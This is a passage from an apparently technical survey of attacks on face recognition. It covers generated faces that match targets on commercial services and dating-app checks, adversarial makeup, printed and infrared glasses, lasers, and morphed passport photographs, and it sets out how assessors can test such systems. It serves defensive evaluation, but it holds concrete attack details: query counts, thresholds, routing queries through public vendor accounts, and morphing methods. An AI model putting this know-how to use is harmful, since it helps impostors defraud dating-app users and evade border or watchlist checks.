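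Embeddings of length one lie on the surface of a sphere, like cities on the surface of the earth. Suppose every point on the equator is the embedding of a man's face, and a woman's embedding is in Paris, at 49 degrees north. The nearest point on the equator is due south of her, 49 degrees away. If the matcher accepts any two embeddings within 70 degrees of each other, it will match the man at that point to her. Only embeddings within 20 degrees of a pole would be too far from the equator to match.

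The equator is a smaller sphere (here a circle) within the larger one. Kim and colleagues call a smaller sphere like this an attributed subsphere if its points nearly always correspond to faces with a chosen attribute. A real embedding has hundreds of entries, and the subspheres Kim and colleagues use extend in 100 independent directions, compared with two for the equator.

They conjectured that such subspheres exist, then looked for them. For male faces, they computed embeddings for about 46,000 photographs and used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the 100 directions that best described the collection. They then turned mixtures of these directions into pictures with an inverse model, a network that generates a face from an embedding. The pictures generally kept the intended sex or ethnic appearance. They were less consistent for children under ten and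 people in hats, possibly because recognition models learn to ignore age and headwear when identifying someone.

### How close the nearest face lies

Let *u* be the target's embedding, with *d* entries and length 1, and let the subsphere extend in *k* directions. We can turn the axes so that these are the first *k* directions. To find the nearest point *v* on the subsphere, keep the first *k* entries of *u*, set the others to zero, and stretch the result back to length 1. If *p* is the vector before stretching, then

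cos(u, v) = (u · p) / |p| = |p|² / |p| = |p|

The squared cosine is therefore the sum of the squares of the first *k* entries of *u*. All *d* squares add up to 1. If *u* points in a random direction, no entry is favoured, so each square averages 1/d and the expected value of the sum is

E[cos²(u, v)] = k/d

On the globe, *d* is 3 and *k* is 2, so the squared cosine averages two thirds. With 512 entries and 100 directions, it averages 100/512, or about 0.195. The typical cosine is the square root of this, about 0.44, or an angle of 64 degrees. Kim and colleagues note that many recognition models have thresholds of at most 70 degrees, or a cosine of 0.34. The nearest face on the subsphere would typically score well above 0.34.

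Most individual targets score close to the typical value. For random directions, the squared cosine follows a beta distribution, and about 95% of the cosines lie between 0.38 and 0.50. Fewer than one in a thousand would fall below 0.34. A single randomly chosen embedding would score close to zero against the target. The attack works because the subsphere contains so many men's faces that one is almost always close enough to any given woman's.

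A higher threshold requires a larger subsphere. For the typical cosine to reach a threshold τ, the number of directions must satisfy

k ≥ d τ²

With 512 entries, a threshold of 0.34 requires about 60 directions, and a threshold of 0.50 requires 128.

Embeddings of real faces are not random directions, so Kim and colleagues compared the formula with embeddings from three collections of photographs. The measured distances agreed with the formula for random subspheres, but for subspheres built from generated faces, the nearest points were slightly closer to the targets than it predicts. They also tried images of random pixels as targets. On two open models, the attack found a face that matched the target in 61–92% of cases, depending on the model and the generator.

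When the attacker had full access to the recognition model, the success rate was between 80% and almost 100%, depending on the attribute, the collection and the generator. A face succeeded if it matched the target and showed the intended attribute, which the target lacked. Most of the faces that failed did not show the attribute. For example, all the faces that one generator made with the Asian subsphere matched their targets in Labeled Faces in the Wild, but an automatic classifier found the attribute in only 83% of them.

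### Learning from a hidden model's scores

An attacker who cannot see the target's embedding can still estimate its position. Kim and colleagues compared the target's photograph with 100 generated reference faces and recorded the similarity scores. These scores serve as coordinates, much as distances to several known towns locate someone on a map. The attacker then uses their own model and generator to produce a face with corresponding coordinates.

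This requires the coordinates to mean much the same thing in different models. To test this, Kim and colleagues drew 10,000 random sets of scores, generated a face from each set with two different models, and used a third model to compare the two faces. The third model accepted almost all the pairs when the references were faces from a subsphere, but hardly any when they were pictures of random pixels. The relationships between faces are evidently quite similar across recognition models, even though the models' embeddings are not interchangeable.

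The attack is non-adaptive, meaning the attacker chooses all the comparisons in advance. Many earlier attacks on hidden models submit an image, change it slightly in response to the score, and repeat this thousands of times. An operator may notice the resulting long series of similar pictures. This attack needs only 100 comparisons per target.

However, a first attack would take far more comparisons than the 100 in the abstract. The reference faces are not perfectly independent, so the attack has to correct for their overlap using their scores against one another. A hundred faces form 4,950 pairs, which brings the total to about 5,050 comparisons. The attacker can reuse these pairwise scores for any number of targets.

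### Results on commercial services

Kim and colleagues tested the attack on Amazon's CompareFaces, which any customer can use to compare two photographs. They used its default threshold of 0.8 and the 0.99 that Amazon recommends for law enforcement. All the faces in the table come from the more successful of two generators. The percentages are consistent with samples of 1,000 target photographs from each collection, except for the 0.01%, which would require a much larger sample.

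| Targets | Generated faces | No queries, 0.8 | No queries, 0.99 | With queries, 0.8 | With queries, 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, Labeled Faces in the Wild | Male | 47.96% | 7.06% | 91.45% | 5.95% |
| Men, Labeled Faces in the Wild | Female | 23.80% | 2.33% | 86.46% | 4.51% |
| Women, FairFace | Male | 0.01% | 0% | 93.87% | 13.70% |
| Men, FairFace | Female | 0% | 0% | 91.00% | 12.33% |

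On FairFace, the attack almost never worked without queries but succeeded in more than 90% of cases with them. This is the strongest evidence that the scores contain information that the surrogate doesn't. On Labeled Faces in the Wild, queries made no clear difference at 0.99. For the women, the figures correspond to 19 successes without queries and 16 with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

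The correction for overlap mattered most, proportionally, at the strict threshold of 0.99. For the women in FairFace, leaving it out reduced the success rate from 13.70% to 0.41% at 0.99, and from 93.87% to 69.33% at 0.8. The choice of generator also mattered. With the newer Arc2Face, the rate was between 67% and 84% at 0.8 and never exceeded 3.27% at 0.99.

Without queries, male faces generated for the women in FairFace succeeded in 67% of cases on one open model and 84% on another, but in only 0.01% of cases on Amazon's service. An assessor with only the two open models would have predicted a serious weakness to transferred attacks, which Amazon's service hardly had, and would not have discovered how much an attacker can learn from its scores.

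In a later comparison on 500 celebrity portraits, the attack did better at the strict threshold of 0.99. With queries, its success rate reached 41.0% for white faces, 40.8% for Black faces and 24.6% for Asian faces, but only 14.6% for male faces and 8.6% for female faces. The main test on Amazon's service used only the male and female attributes, and its results for those were similar. The higher figures therefore seem to come mainly from the choice of attribute. Some may also include easier cases, because the researchers made a face of every type for every portrait without excluding targets who already had the attribute.

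At 0.8, the rates in the same comparison were 92–99% with queries. Without queries, they were 22–63%, while a competing attack that edits an existing portrait with a diffusion model reached 30%. Most of the advantage over that attack came from access to scores.

It isn't clear how well the attack works against a new photograph of the target. This matters because a real check compares the face with an enrolled photograph that the attacker may not have. Kim and colleagues had two photographs of each celebrity. They generated the face from one and report success rates against both, but all 22 percentages are identical for the two photographs. This is very unlikely unless someone copied one set of results into the wrong table. The rates in the main test are for the same photograph that the attack used, which is the easiest case.

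The results on a service from the Chinese company Tencent were less consistent. At the lower of two thresholds, queries raised the success rate for white faces on FairFace from zero to 73%. On Labeled Faces in the Wild, they reduced it from 92% to 82% at the lower threshold and from 62% to 25% at the higher one. Kim and colleagues do not explain the decrease. Queries can evidently lower the success rate when the surrogate already closely matches the hidden model.

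More recent papers offer weaker evidence about commercial matchers. Ahmadieh and Karimian's papers on DiffAttack and Adv-TGD show confidence scores from the service Face++ above example portraits. DiffAttack's examples include scores of 76.1 and 76.6, but a competing attack reached 78.4 on another portrait. A few selected examples without a threshold are not enough to calculate a success rate.

### What a second look would catch

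Kim and colleagues also tested generated faces on three dating apps, using profile pictures made from their own selfies. The apps' face checks awarded verification badges even though the person in front of the camera visibly differed from the person in the profile, for example in sex. They describe the attack as only partially effective on one of the apps. They give no count of attempts, so the result shows that such a breach is possible but not how often it would succeed.

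The badge is supposed to assure other users that the profile shows its owner. An impostor could use a generated face to exploit that trust, and Kim and colleagues mention romance scams as a likely use. The attack suits this kind of check because the user chooses the profile picture and then appears in person with an unaltered face.

The same picture would be much less useful at a border. A traveller can't wear a generated face, and if it were in his passport, any officer who compared it with him would object. The passport officials mentioned earlier accepted one impostor in seven, but they would presumably notice a man holding a woman's passport. The attack therefore often succeeds against software, but where a person also compares the two faces, the chance of fooling both is near zero.

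The security of the check therefore depends on whether a person compares the two pictures. If a bank's software compares a selfie with an identity document and nobody looks at them, the visible difference doesn't stop the attack. An employee who sees the pictures side by side for even a few seconds will probably stop it. An employee who sees only the generated face can judge only whether it looks natural. Kim and colleagues used classifiers to judge the attributes, so their success rates don't measure how natural the faces look to people.

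### What a black-box test needs

Testing whether an attack transfers requires held-out models, which played no part in making the images. The assessor also can't use them to choose the attack's settings or select the best images, because either would adapt the attack to them. Averages over several held-out models can hide large differences, such as FaceNet's greater resistance to DiffAttack, so the assessor should report each model separately. The models should also cover different network designs and training datasets.

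Open models can show whether an attack transfers at all, but the experiments on Amazon's service show why an assessor also has to test the matcher that the operator uses. Vendors can replace the model behind a service without changing its name, so results from 2025 may no longer apply. The report should give the test date and, if the vendor discloses it, the software version. After an update, the assessor can retest the old images but should also make new ones, because an attacker would adapt to the new model.

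A test should use the operator's own threshold. On Amazon's service, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.99 cut the attack's success rate from 94% to 14%. Kim and colleagues do not give the false match rates at these two settings, so their results can't be compared with tests at false match rates of one in 100 or one in 1,000. A useful control for generated faces would be other faces of the same sex and ethnic appearance, made by the same generator but without reference to the target.

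The people in the test photographs should resemble the system's users. Each target needs at least two photographs, one that the attack may use and another that serves as the enrolled record. If the same photograph is used for both, the result depends on the attacker having the exact picture in the database.

The assessor should count every comparison that an attack uses, including preparation and failed attempts. The attack by Kim and colleagues uses about 5,050 comparisons for one target and 104,950 for 1,000 targets, or about 105 each. The single-target total matters for a search aimed at one person, and the 1,000-target figures matter for large-scale fraud. The assessor should also report what the system returned, because an attack that needs scores can't work in the same way if the system returns only yes or no.

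Limiting attempts at the operator's own check may not protect it. If the vendor sells the same matcher to the public, the attacker can make all the comparisons through an ordinary customer account and submit a face to the operator only once, when it is finished. An assessor therefore has to find out who else can query the model, and test with the access those customers have.

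## Testing altered faces in front of a camera

Most of the attacks described so far produce an image file. At a passport gate or under a street camera, the attacker has to wear the alteration, and a camera he doesn't control takes the picture. An alteration that works in the file can fail there because of how it was printed, the angle of his head or the lighting.

### What gets lost between the file and the face

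Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues measured how much printing distorts an alteration in *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016). Attacks that could change any pixel of the face always succeeded, with an average change of only 1.7 levels per pixel. But when they printed an alteration and scanned it back in, the average error was 22.9 levels, more than 13 times as large. The printer's errors would swamp such a faint pattern, even if someone could apply it to skin.

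Printers also can't produce every colour. In *Accessorize in the Dark* (2023), Cohen and Sharif photographed a printed grey scale with a near-infrared camera. Of the 256 levels in the file, they could reproduce only those between about 40 and 180, so a design that relies on darker or brighter greys would lose part of its effect.

Cameras capture less detail in faces that are farther away. Guetta, Shabtai and colleagues (2021), in *Dodging Attack Using Carefully Crafted Natural Makeup*, tested disguises in a corridor with a system that accepted faces as small as 15 by 15 pixels. The recognition model needs 112 by 112, so the system would have to enlarge the smallest faces from 225 pixels to 12,544. An eyelash or a thin printed line disappears in a 15 by 15 image, but a darker cheek remains visible.

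Video compression removes more detail. The corridor cameras sent ten full HD pictures a second at no more than 1,280 kilobits per second. Uncompressed colour video at the same resolution and frame rate would need about 498,000, or 390 times as much. Much of the reduction comes from not resending the unchanging walls, so the face loses proportionally less detail, but compression still degrades fine patterns.

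Pose and lighting change how the alteration looks on camera. When the wearer turns his head, one side of his glasses looks smaller and the other appears to move across the cheek. An overhead lamp adds shadows that the attacker didn't plan for.

### Optimising for many pictures at once

Researchers deal with this by looking for one alteration that works on average over many pictures. Let δ be the alteration, and let T₁ to Tₙ be *n* conditions, each with its own pose, distance, lighting and small errors in how the wearer puts the disguise on. Dodging then minimises the average score

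[s(f(T₁(x, δ)), f(r)) + … + s(f(Tₙ(x, δ)), f(r))] / n

This method is known as expectation over transformation. The conditions can come from real photographs of the wearer, from simulated changes, or from both. Cohen and Sharif, like Sharif and colleagues, also penalise colours that the printer can't reproduce and abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, which cameras record poorly.

Suppose an attacker has two designs for a pair of glasses and the match threshold is 0.30.

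| Design | Facing the camera | Turned left | Turned right | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.27 |

A search that uses only the frontal photograph selects A, and the system recognises the wearer as soon as he turns his head. A search that uses all three photographs selects B, which stays below the threshold in each. However, a low average score doesn't guarantee success in every pose. A design with scores of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.60 would have a lower average than B but would fail in one pose, which might be enough for a watchlist camera to identify the wearer.

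The attack also gets weaker when one disguise has to work in all poses, as it must for someone walking past a camera. *ImU* (An, Yao and colleagues, 2023) describes an impersonation attack that searches StyleGAN's latent space for changes a person could make with cosmetics. When eight photographs of one attacker were altered separately, the face recognition model's confidence that they showed the target was close to 1 for all eight. When all eight had to share the same change, its confidence ranged from 0.49 to nearly 1.

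### Printed eyeglass frames

Sharif and colleagues printed patterns on glossy paper and fixed them to ordinary eyeglass frames. Three of the researchers wore the glasses in a room without outside windows, at a fixed distance from the camera, with a neutral expression and only slight changes of pose. The team had full access to both recognition models. Each model chose the most probable person from a fixed list, so a dodging attack succeeded whenever the model chose anyone other than the wearer.

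| Wearer | People on the model's list | Dodging | Impersonation | Impersonation with a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 100% | 88% | 48% |
| B | 10 | 97% | 88% | 75% |
| C | 10 | 80% | 16% | 0% |
| A | 143 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| B | 143 | 100% | 16% | 0% |
| C | 143 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the last column, an impersonation counts only if the model's confidence also exceeded a threshold that still let the model accept about 92% of honest attempts. The threshold reduces the average impersonation rate from 68% to 54%. Four of the six results in that column are 0% or 100%, so success depended mostly on the wearer and target. Six pairs are too few to estimate how often an impostor could pass as a chosen person.

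Wearer C never dodged recognition by the smaller model when he wore frames of the normal size. The researchers suspect this was because he was the only one who wore glasses in the training photographs. He succeeded with larger frames, which covered 10% of the image, but the researchers acknowledge that these were more conspicuous.

An and colleagues later tried printed frames against a model that could identify more than 2,600 people. In the four photographs they show, the model never identified the wearer as the target. They were promoting a competing attack, but the failure fits their explanation that the original experiment used models that could identify far fewer people.

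The 2016 paper counts an attack as inconspicuous only if neither a person in the room nor someone watching the camera feed would notice it. Sharif and colleagues did not test whether their frames met this standard. They say that only a study with human participants could measure it adequately, and they leave that for later work.

In 2019, the same four researchers published frames designed by a generative network. Guetta and colleagues say printed frames of both kinds look abnormal, but they didn't ask observers either.

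### Makeup on twenty people in a corridor

Guetta and colleagues used makeup because people wear it every day and officials rarely ask them to remove it, though they often ask people to take off hats and glasses. The researchers put their participants, ten women and ten men aged 20 to 28, on a watchlist with everyone in the Labeled Faces in the Wild dataset.

For each participant, the researchers added digital makeup to a frontal photograph until FaceNet, their surrogate model, no longer recognised the person. A makeup artist then copied the makeup onto the participant's face. The system in the corridor used a different model, a version of ArcFace, so the test also measured how well the attack transferred between models.

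Each participant walked down the corridor three times, once without makeup, once with randomly chosen makeup and once with the adversarial makeup. Two cameras with different angles and lighting filmed each walk. The table gives the share of frames with a detected face in which the system recognised the participant.

| Participants | No makeup | Random makeup | Adversarial makeup |
|---|---|---|---|
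| Women | 42.61% | 31.69% | 0.90% |
| Men | 52.53% | 35.78% | 1.53% |
| All | 47.57% | 33.73% | 1.22% |

The random makeup, which served as a control, lowered the recognition rate by 14 percentage points. The adversarial makeup lowered it by another 33, so about 70% of the total effect came from choosing the makeup to fool a model. Stronger makeup doesn't explain the difference, because the random makeup was slightly more colourful on average.

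The control also shows why a digital test isn't enough. In the digital photographs, the system recognised all 20 participants with random makeup, which suggested that ordinary makeup didn't interfere with recognition. In the corridor, however, random makeup stopped the system from recognising participants in more than a quarter of the frames where it would otherwise have done so.

Even without makeup, the system missed more than half the frames. The rate for individual participants ranged from 21% to 74%, so many scores must have been close to the threshold or below it. The threshold may have been strict. Guetta and colleagues don't give its false match rate, but they describe it as a cosine distance of 0.42, which would correspond to a similarity of 0.58. Deb and colleagues used a similarity of 0.28 for another version of ArcFace. With a more lenient threshold, the system would probably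 have recognised more frames in all three conditions.

The claim that the makeup looks natural rests on the researchers' own rules. They used only conventional techniques and everyday colours, and stopped adding makeup as soon as the surrogate failed. They state that it will not raise suspicion, but they didn't ask anyone who saw the participants whether it did. Half of the participants were men, and contouring or eyeshadow that looks ordinary on a woman might attract attention on a man.

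### From recognised frames to alerts

A recognition rate of 1.22% per frame sounds negligible, but a passer-by appears in many frames. If the frames were independent, the chance that the system would recognise him in at least one of 50 would be

1 − (1 − 0.0122)^50 ≈ 46%

Frames a tenth of a second apart, like repeated attempts at a gate, are not independent, so the true figure for a person with this recognition rate is between 1.22% and 46%.

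Recognition rates also varied between participants. The system never recognised 12 of the 20 in their adversarial makeup, but it recognised one man in 5.22% of frames. Calculating the chance separately for each participant and then averaging lowers it from 46% to 29%, even if the frames are independent.

This arithmetic can be checked against the experiment's results. A full walk past both cameras produced roughly 100 usable frames. If the frames were independent and the recognition rate were the same for everyone, the system should have recognised about 14 of the 20 participants at least once, but it recognised eight.

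However, to avoid false alarms, Guetta and colleagues required seven recognised frames for an alert. From the percentages for each camera, we can work out how many frames the system recognised for each participant, and therefore how many people would have triggered an alert under different rules.

| Recognised frames needed for an alert | Participants in adversarial makeup who would trigger one |
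|---|---|
| 1 | 8 of 20 |
| 2 | 6 of 20 |
| 3 | 4 of 20 |
| 5 | 2 of 20 |
| 7 | 0 of 20 |

The man with the 5.22% recognition rate was recognised in six of about 115 frames, one short of the seven needed for an alert. The table assumes that the system adds up frames from both cameras. If the seven frames have to come from one camera or be consecutive, an alert is even harder to trigger.

Under this rule, if frames were independent and each had a 1.22% chance of being recognised, the chance of seven recognised frames out of 50 would be about one in 400,000. But recognised frames tend to come in bursts, for instance when the person briefly looks straight at the camera under a lamp. This correlation makes seven recognised frames more likely, even though it makes it less likely that any frame is recognised at all.

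The same rule worked well on people without a disguise. At the average rate of 47.57%, the system should recognise about 24 frames out of 50, far more than seven. With random makeup, 19 of the 20 participants still reached seven over the whole walk.

An operator could catch more disguised people by requiring fewer matching frames for an alert, but every passer-by also creates about 100 chances for a false match with somebody on the list. With a one-frame rule, a single false match would send an officer after the wrong person. Nobody in adversarial makeup reached seven frames, but because only 20 people were tested, the true share who would trigger an alert could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

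### Painted patterns and the limits of simulation

The results of *Adversarial Camouflage*, the 2026 study of conspicuous face patterns, were much less favourable to the attacker. The researchers optimised patterns of stripes and V shapes to work on any face, whereas Guetta and colleagues designed makeup for each participant. They first used an image generator to paint the patterns onto 92 photographs of 32 people. Then they painted three patterns on 20 real faces and took 1,120 pictures, including some without paint, in five poses and at two distances.

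The next table shows the average error of ten recognition models when they compared pictures of the same person.

| Pattern | Generated images | Real faces |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Random | 12.0% | 5.1% |
| Optimised chevrons, any colour | 73.8% | 19.8% |
| Optimised stripes, limited colours | 30.7% | 17.2% |

The chevrons caused more than twice as many errors as the stripes on generated images, but only slightly more on real faces. The researchers conclude that simulation generally ranks the patterns correctly. It did rank these three correctly, but it greatly overestimated how effective the best one would be.

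Failure rates also varied widely between models. With the chevrons, one version of FaceNet failed in 51% of comparisons, while a compact network called IResNet18 failed in 3%. IResNet100, a larger network of the same type, failed in 5%. IResNet100 and the model that Guetta and colleagues attacked are both 100-layer networks from the same public library.

Inaccurate painting probably explains only part of the gap between simulation and reality. When the researchers made small random changes to the colour, width and angle of the digital patterns, accuracy usually changed by less than one percentage point, and by about four points at most. The real brushwork may have deviated from the patterns more than these changes did.

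The researchers think the photography matters more. They took all the pictures of each person on one day, in consistent light and at high quality, and adjusted the models' thresholds to the unpainted pictures. Similarity scores were therefore high to begin with, and the paint often didn't lower them below the threshold. In the corridor, by contrast, the system was already failing on more than half the frames.

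The two studies are therefore compatible. A disguise doesn't have to lower the score as much when the camera, pose and lighting have already lowered it. Tailored makeup may also work better than one pattern for everybody, but no experiment has compared the two on the same people and cameras.

In the paper's "Human Evaluation" section, participants wore the patterns, but nobody judged how they looked. The striped faces would be unlikely to pass as ordinary in an airport.

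### Asking people about natural style changes

Of the researchers who wore or applied these disguises, only An and colleagues asked observers about them. They argue that changing the whole face can attract less attention than adding a small but strange object, and compare a person in everyday makeup with one in weird glasses at a security check. Their attack limits how far each feature in StyleGAN's latent space can move, based on how much that feature normally varies between faces.

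They asked 240 online participants to compare their makeup images with images of the printed glasses. They report that "about 70% more users" found the glasses more noticeable. Assuming everyone chose one or the other, the split would be about 63% to 37% if the 70% is a ratio, or 85% to 15% if it is a difference in percentage points. Either way, the makeup was less noticeable, but the glasses were a weak comparison. Participants weren't asked to compare it with ordinary makeup, so the result doesn't show that it looks normal.

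Another 100 participants judged whether an altered face showed the attacker or the target, and all of them chose the attacker. This rules out the possibility that the attack simply generates the target's face. It also suggests that an officer could catch an impostor by comparing him with the photograph on record. About 95% of participants also matched the makeup on a frontal face with the same makeup on a face in another pose.

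These participants saw generated pictures on a screen and did not meet anyone wearing the makeup. Cosmetics students applied it to real attackers, but the evidence from that part is a few series of photographs. In one series, the commercial service Clarifai gave the target a confidence of at least 0.92 in all four pictures, compared with at most 0.03 without makeup.

However, the researchers had trained the service to distinguish only eight people. In digital tests on larger models, they mostly attacked targets who already ranked among the likeliest matches for the attacker, a choice that an impostor with a stolen passport usually doesn't have. When they chose from everyone a model was trained to recognise, the average success rate was about 44%, compared with more than 90% for the likeliest fifth of matches.

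### Infrared glasses and lasers

Near-infrared cameras, which phones and laptops use for face login, provide their own invisible light, so they work in the dark and are less affected by room lighting. Cohen and Sharif wanted to know whether this also protects the cameras against adversarial glasses. They tested six models, each of which compared infrared pictures with ordinary photographs of at most about 360 people and chose the most similar person.

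Three people wore the glasses in a dark room, and the researchers took ten pictures for each attack. When they had full access to the model, dodging succeeded in 98% of pictures and impersonation in 78%. Against a model trained to resist such attacks, impersonation fell to 37%, but dodging still succeeded in 97%.

As with the 2016 frames, most impersonations either always worked or hardly ever did. Of the 18 combinations of wearer, target and model, 12 succeeded in all ten pictures and two in none. The ten pictures of each combination are therefore far from independent tests.

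The experiment also tested transfer between four of the models. The averages below are calculated from the published results.

| Attack | Digital, same model | Worn, same model | Digital, other models | Worn, other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dodging | 100% | 98% | 57% | 26% |
| Impersonation | 86% | 78% | 22% | 12% |

Wearing the glasses lowered the success rate only slightly when the attacker knew the model, but roughly halved it on other models. The digital and physical tests used different pictures and goals, so the comparison is rough. It still suggests that an attacker facing an unknown model at a real door would succeed much less often than the headline figures indicate. A match threshold would also have stopped some impersonations, because these tests only required the target to be the top match.

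Cohen and Sharif chose glasses partly to avoid making observers suspicious, but they didn't ask any observers whether the glasses looked suspicious. They report that attacks on face masks made the masks conspicuous by adding odd facial features to them.

Other researchers change the light, some by projecting visible patterns onto the face, which takes bulky equipment and is easy to notice. *The Invisible Polyjuice Potion* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, University of Kansas, 2024) instead uses a small infrared laser diode, mounted in a pair of glasses and pointed at the camera. The beam creates a pattern of rings on the sensor, which changes the face in the recorded image. The wearer can adjust this pattern while the camera keeps taking pictures, which isn't possible with a printed one. The paper gives a success rate of 80% within eight seconds as an example.

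The attack needs a camera that is close and stays in line with the laser. The researchers assume a distance of 20 to 60 centimetres, which fits a door terminal but not a camera on a lamp post.

Wang and colleagues at Kansas judge their own attack to be stealthy, unlike printed glasses and projected patterns. People in the room can't see the infrared light, but the sensor records it, and the sample pictures show a bright dot and reddish rings that an officer at the screens could notice. The attack therefore meets only half of the 2016 definition, and the Kansas researchers explicitly assume that most systems have no human observer.

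Older light-based attacks may no longer work. In an earlier study, glasses with infrared lamps had kept software from detecting a face. The Kansas researchers ran two current face detectors on pictures from that study, and both found the faces.

| Disguise | Evidence that it looks inconspicuous |
|---|---|
| Printed glasses (Sharif and colleagues) | None; the researchers call for a study |
| Everyday makeup (Guetta and colleagues) | None; rules for colours and techniques |
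| Makeup from StyleGAN (An and colleagues) | Of 240 people asked, more found the printed glasses noticeable than the makeup, on screen |
| Infrared glasses (Cohen and Sharif) | None |
| Infrared laser (Wang and colleagues, Kansas) | The researchers' own rating |

None of these studies put a disguised person in front of a guard. A useful test would send three groups past the operator's staff, one in adversarial makeup, one in ordinary makeup and one without makeup, and record whom the staff stop before they learn the test's purpose.

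### What a gate can require and a street cannot

A gate operator can make people take off hats and glasses, stand on a mark and look into the camera. Removing glasses would stop attacks that use printed or infrared frames, and would also remove the laser's mount. An and colleagues note that visa photographs must already be free of such accessories. Cohen and Sharif recommend that staff check for accessories, although they consider this relatively expensive.

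Makeup is harder to forbid because few operators could ask every traveller to wash their face, and an officer can't tell by looking whether someone chose a blusher to change a similarity score. At a passport gate, however, an attacker has to impersonate someone else. The strong corridor results are for dodging, and the evidence for impersonation with real makeup comes from a handful of photographs.

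Controlled light and a fixed position raise the scores of honest travellers, which lets the operator set a stricter threshold. But they also help an attacker prepare, because he knows exactly which conditions the disguise has to withstand. The 2016 glasses worked under these conditions. To find out which effect is larger at a particular gate, an assessor has to test disguises there, at the operator's threshold.

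On a street, the police can't tell passers-by to remove their sunglasses or face the camera, and they can't choose the weather. Match scores are lower and vary more even for people who aren't trying to avoid recognition, so someone who is trying needs less help from an altered face. But he can't choose the angle, distance or light either, so Sharif and colleagues expected that attacks on a street would have to be more robust than theirs.

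When a street camera's software finds no face, it has nothing to compare, and the wanted person walks on. But a turnstile that checks visitors against a list of banned people stays shut until its camera finds a face, as Wang and colleagues at Kansas point out. A scarf over the face may therefore be enough to avoid a match in the street, though police nearby may notice it. A banned visitor at the turnstile has to show a face that the software can detect but not recognise.

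To test a street system, an assessor should use the installed cameras and have the same volunteers walk past with and without a disguise, in different weather and at different times of day. The main result should be how many volunteers trigger an alert under the operator's own rule. The assessor should also report how many frames of each volunteer the system recognised, because this shows how close the rest came to triggering an alert.

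## Altered photographs in passports and other enrolled records

An attacker who gets an altered photograph into a passport has to deceive a caseworker only once, at the application, and can then go to the gate with his own face, whereas a disguise has to work every time the wearer faces a camera. The altered photograph stays in use for as long as the passport is valid, often ten years. A gate can check that the photograph in the chip is the one the state issued, but not whether it was altered before the passport was issued.

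Modern passports are hard to forge, so fraudsters try to get the passport office to issue a real one with a misleading photo. Robertson, Mungall and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting morphed passport photos*, call the result a "fraudulently obtained but genuine" passport.

### Why one photograph can match two people

A morph is a single photograph that blends the faces of two or more people, usually so that they can share a document. Let *a* and *b* be the embeddings of two people, each of length 1. The point halfway between them on the sphere is

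m = (a + b) / |a + b|

The angle between *m* and each person is half the angle between the two people, so the scores are

s(m, a) = s(m, b) = √((1 + s(a, b)) / 2)

In the earlier example, Anna's record (1, 0) and Ben's unaltered face (0.47, 0.88) scored 0.47 against each other, just below the threshold of 0.50. The point halfway between them, about (0.86, 0.51), scores about 0.86 against both.

Ben was unusually close to Anna. The embeddings of two unrelated people are nearly at right angles, with a score of about 0, and the point halfway between them scores √½, or about 0.71, against each. The score at a gate is lower because the live picture differs from the one used in the morph. If a traveller normally scores 0.80 against his own photograph, and the day-to-day differences are unrelated to the other person's face, he will score about 0.80 × 0.71 = 0.57 against the morph.

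| Photograph in the passport | Traveller's score at the gate |
|---|---|
| His own | 0.80 |
| A morph of him and an unrelated person | 0.57 |
| The unrelated person's | about 0 |

Deb and colleagues' threshold for ArcFace was 0.28, so both people would pass easily. Even a blend of three unrelated people would score about 0.46 against each of them. These figures are idealised because morphing software blends pictures, not embeddings, and the embedding of the blended picture may not be exactly in the middle.

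The calculation also suggests why better face recognition doesn't solve the problem. If a model recognises the traveller more reliably and gives him 0.90 against his own photograph, his score against the morph also rises, to 0.64. In May 2026 Mei Ngan of NIST presented results showing that products from five leading developers missed far fewer genuine matches than seven years earlier but were little, if at all, less vulnerable to morphs, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*. NIST counts a morph as successful only if both people match it, at a false match rate of one in 10,000, according to its *FATE MORPH*.

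### Blending and optimising

An attacker can make an ordinary morph without access to a recognition model. A typical program finds the eyes, nose, mouth and other landmarks in both portraits, moves them to intermediate positions and averages the colours. Ngan and Grother (2025), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, note that people without much technical skill can do this with phone apps and free desktop software. The blend may leave traces around the irises, nostrils, lips and eyebrows, but an attacker can retouch them, or print and rescan the picture.

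The best partners for a shared photograph are of the same sex and similar in age and ethnic background, because each must be able to claim that it shows only him. The picture resembles both people, which is probably why it works on so many different face matchers.

An optimised image is closer to the attacks in earlier sections. The attacker adjusts the picture until a recognition model matches it to a second person, though it may still look only like the first. This helps at the passport office, where the caseworker sees a good likeness of the applicant, but it is a disadvantage at the border, where an officer who looks at the passport sees a photo of someone other than the traveller. The image also has to work on the gate's model, which may differ from the one the attacker used. *AdvFaceGAN*, which presents an attack aimed at two identities at once, argues that Deb and colleagues' AdvFaces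 has limited success on other models because it was trained only against FaceNet.

### The McAfee demonstration

In August 2020 the security company McAfee published an optimised attack in *Dopple-ganging up on Facial Recognition Systems* (Chick, 2020). In the paper's scenario, a man on a no-fly list has an accomplice apply for a passport. The submitted photo has to look like the accomplice, but the airport's software has to match it to the man on the list.

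The team trained CycleGAN, a set of networks that translates one kind of picture into another, on 1,500 video stills each of Jesse Chick, the intern who led the research, and a colleague called Steve. The networks learned to turn one man's face into the other's. During training, the team checked the results with an open-source version of FaceNet and kept only the images that it matched to the wrong man. Early images were visibly mixtures of the two men. After a couple of hundred rounds of training, the team considered the pictures good enough for a passport.

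A desktop webcam took the place of the airport camera. The software matched Steve with a real photograph of himself and did not match him with a real photograph of Jesse, but it did match him with the generated photograph of Jesse. It did not match a third man, Sam, with any of the three pictures, so the generated image did not match everyone.

The demonstration shows that software that checks faces alone can accept the wrong man when the attacker knows the model. It is weak evidence that the attack would work at a real border. The team had no access to a passport system and left attacks on models the attacker cannot inspect to future work. Their version of FaceNet was about 95% accurate in their own tests, compared with a published 99.63% for the original. Chick gives no success rate, only filmed examples with one pair of men, and no passport official examined the picture. He also expects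 a human checker would probably notice the difference between attacker and accomplice.

A simple blend of the two men would have been a useful control. Ordinary morphs already fool leading matchers, so without this comparison we can't tell how much the optimisation added.

### Morphed passports that officials have found

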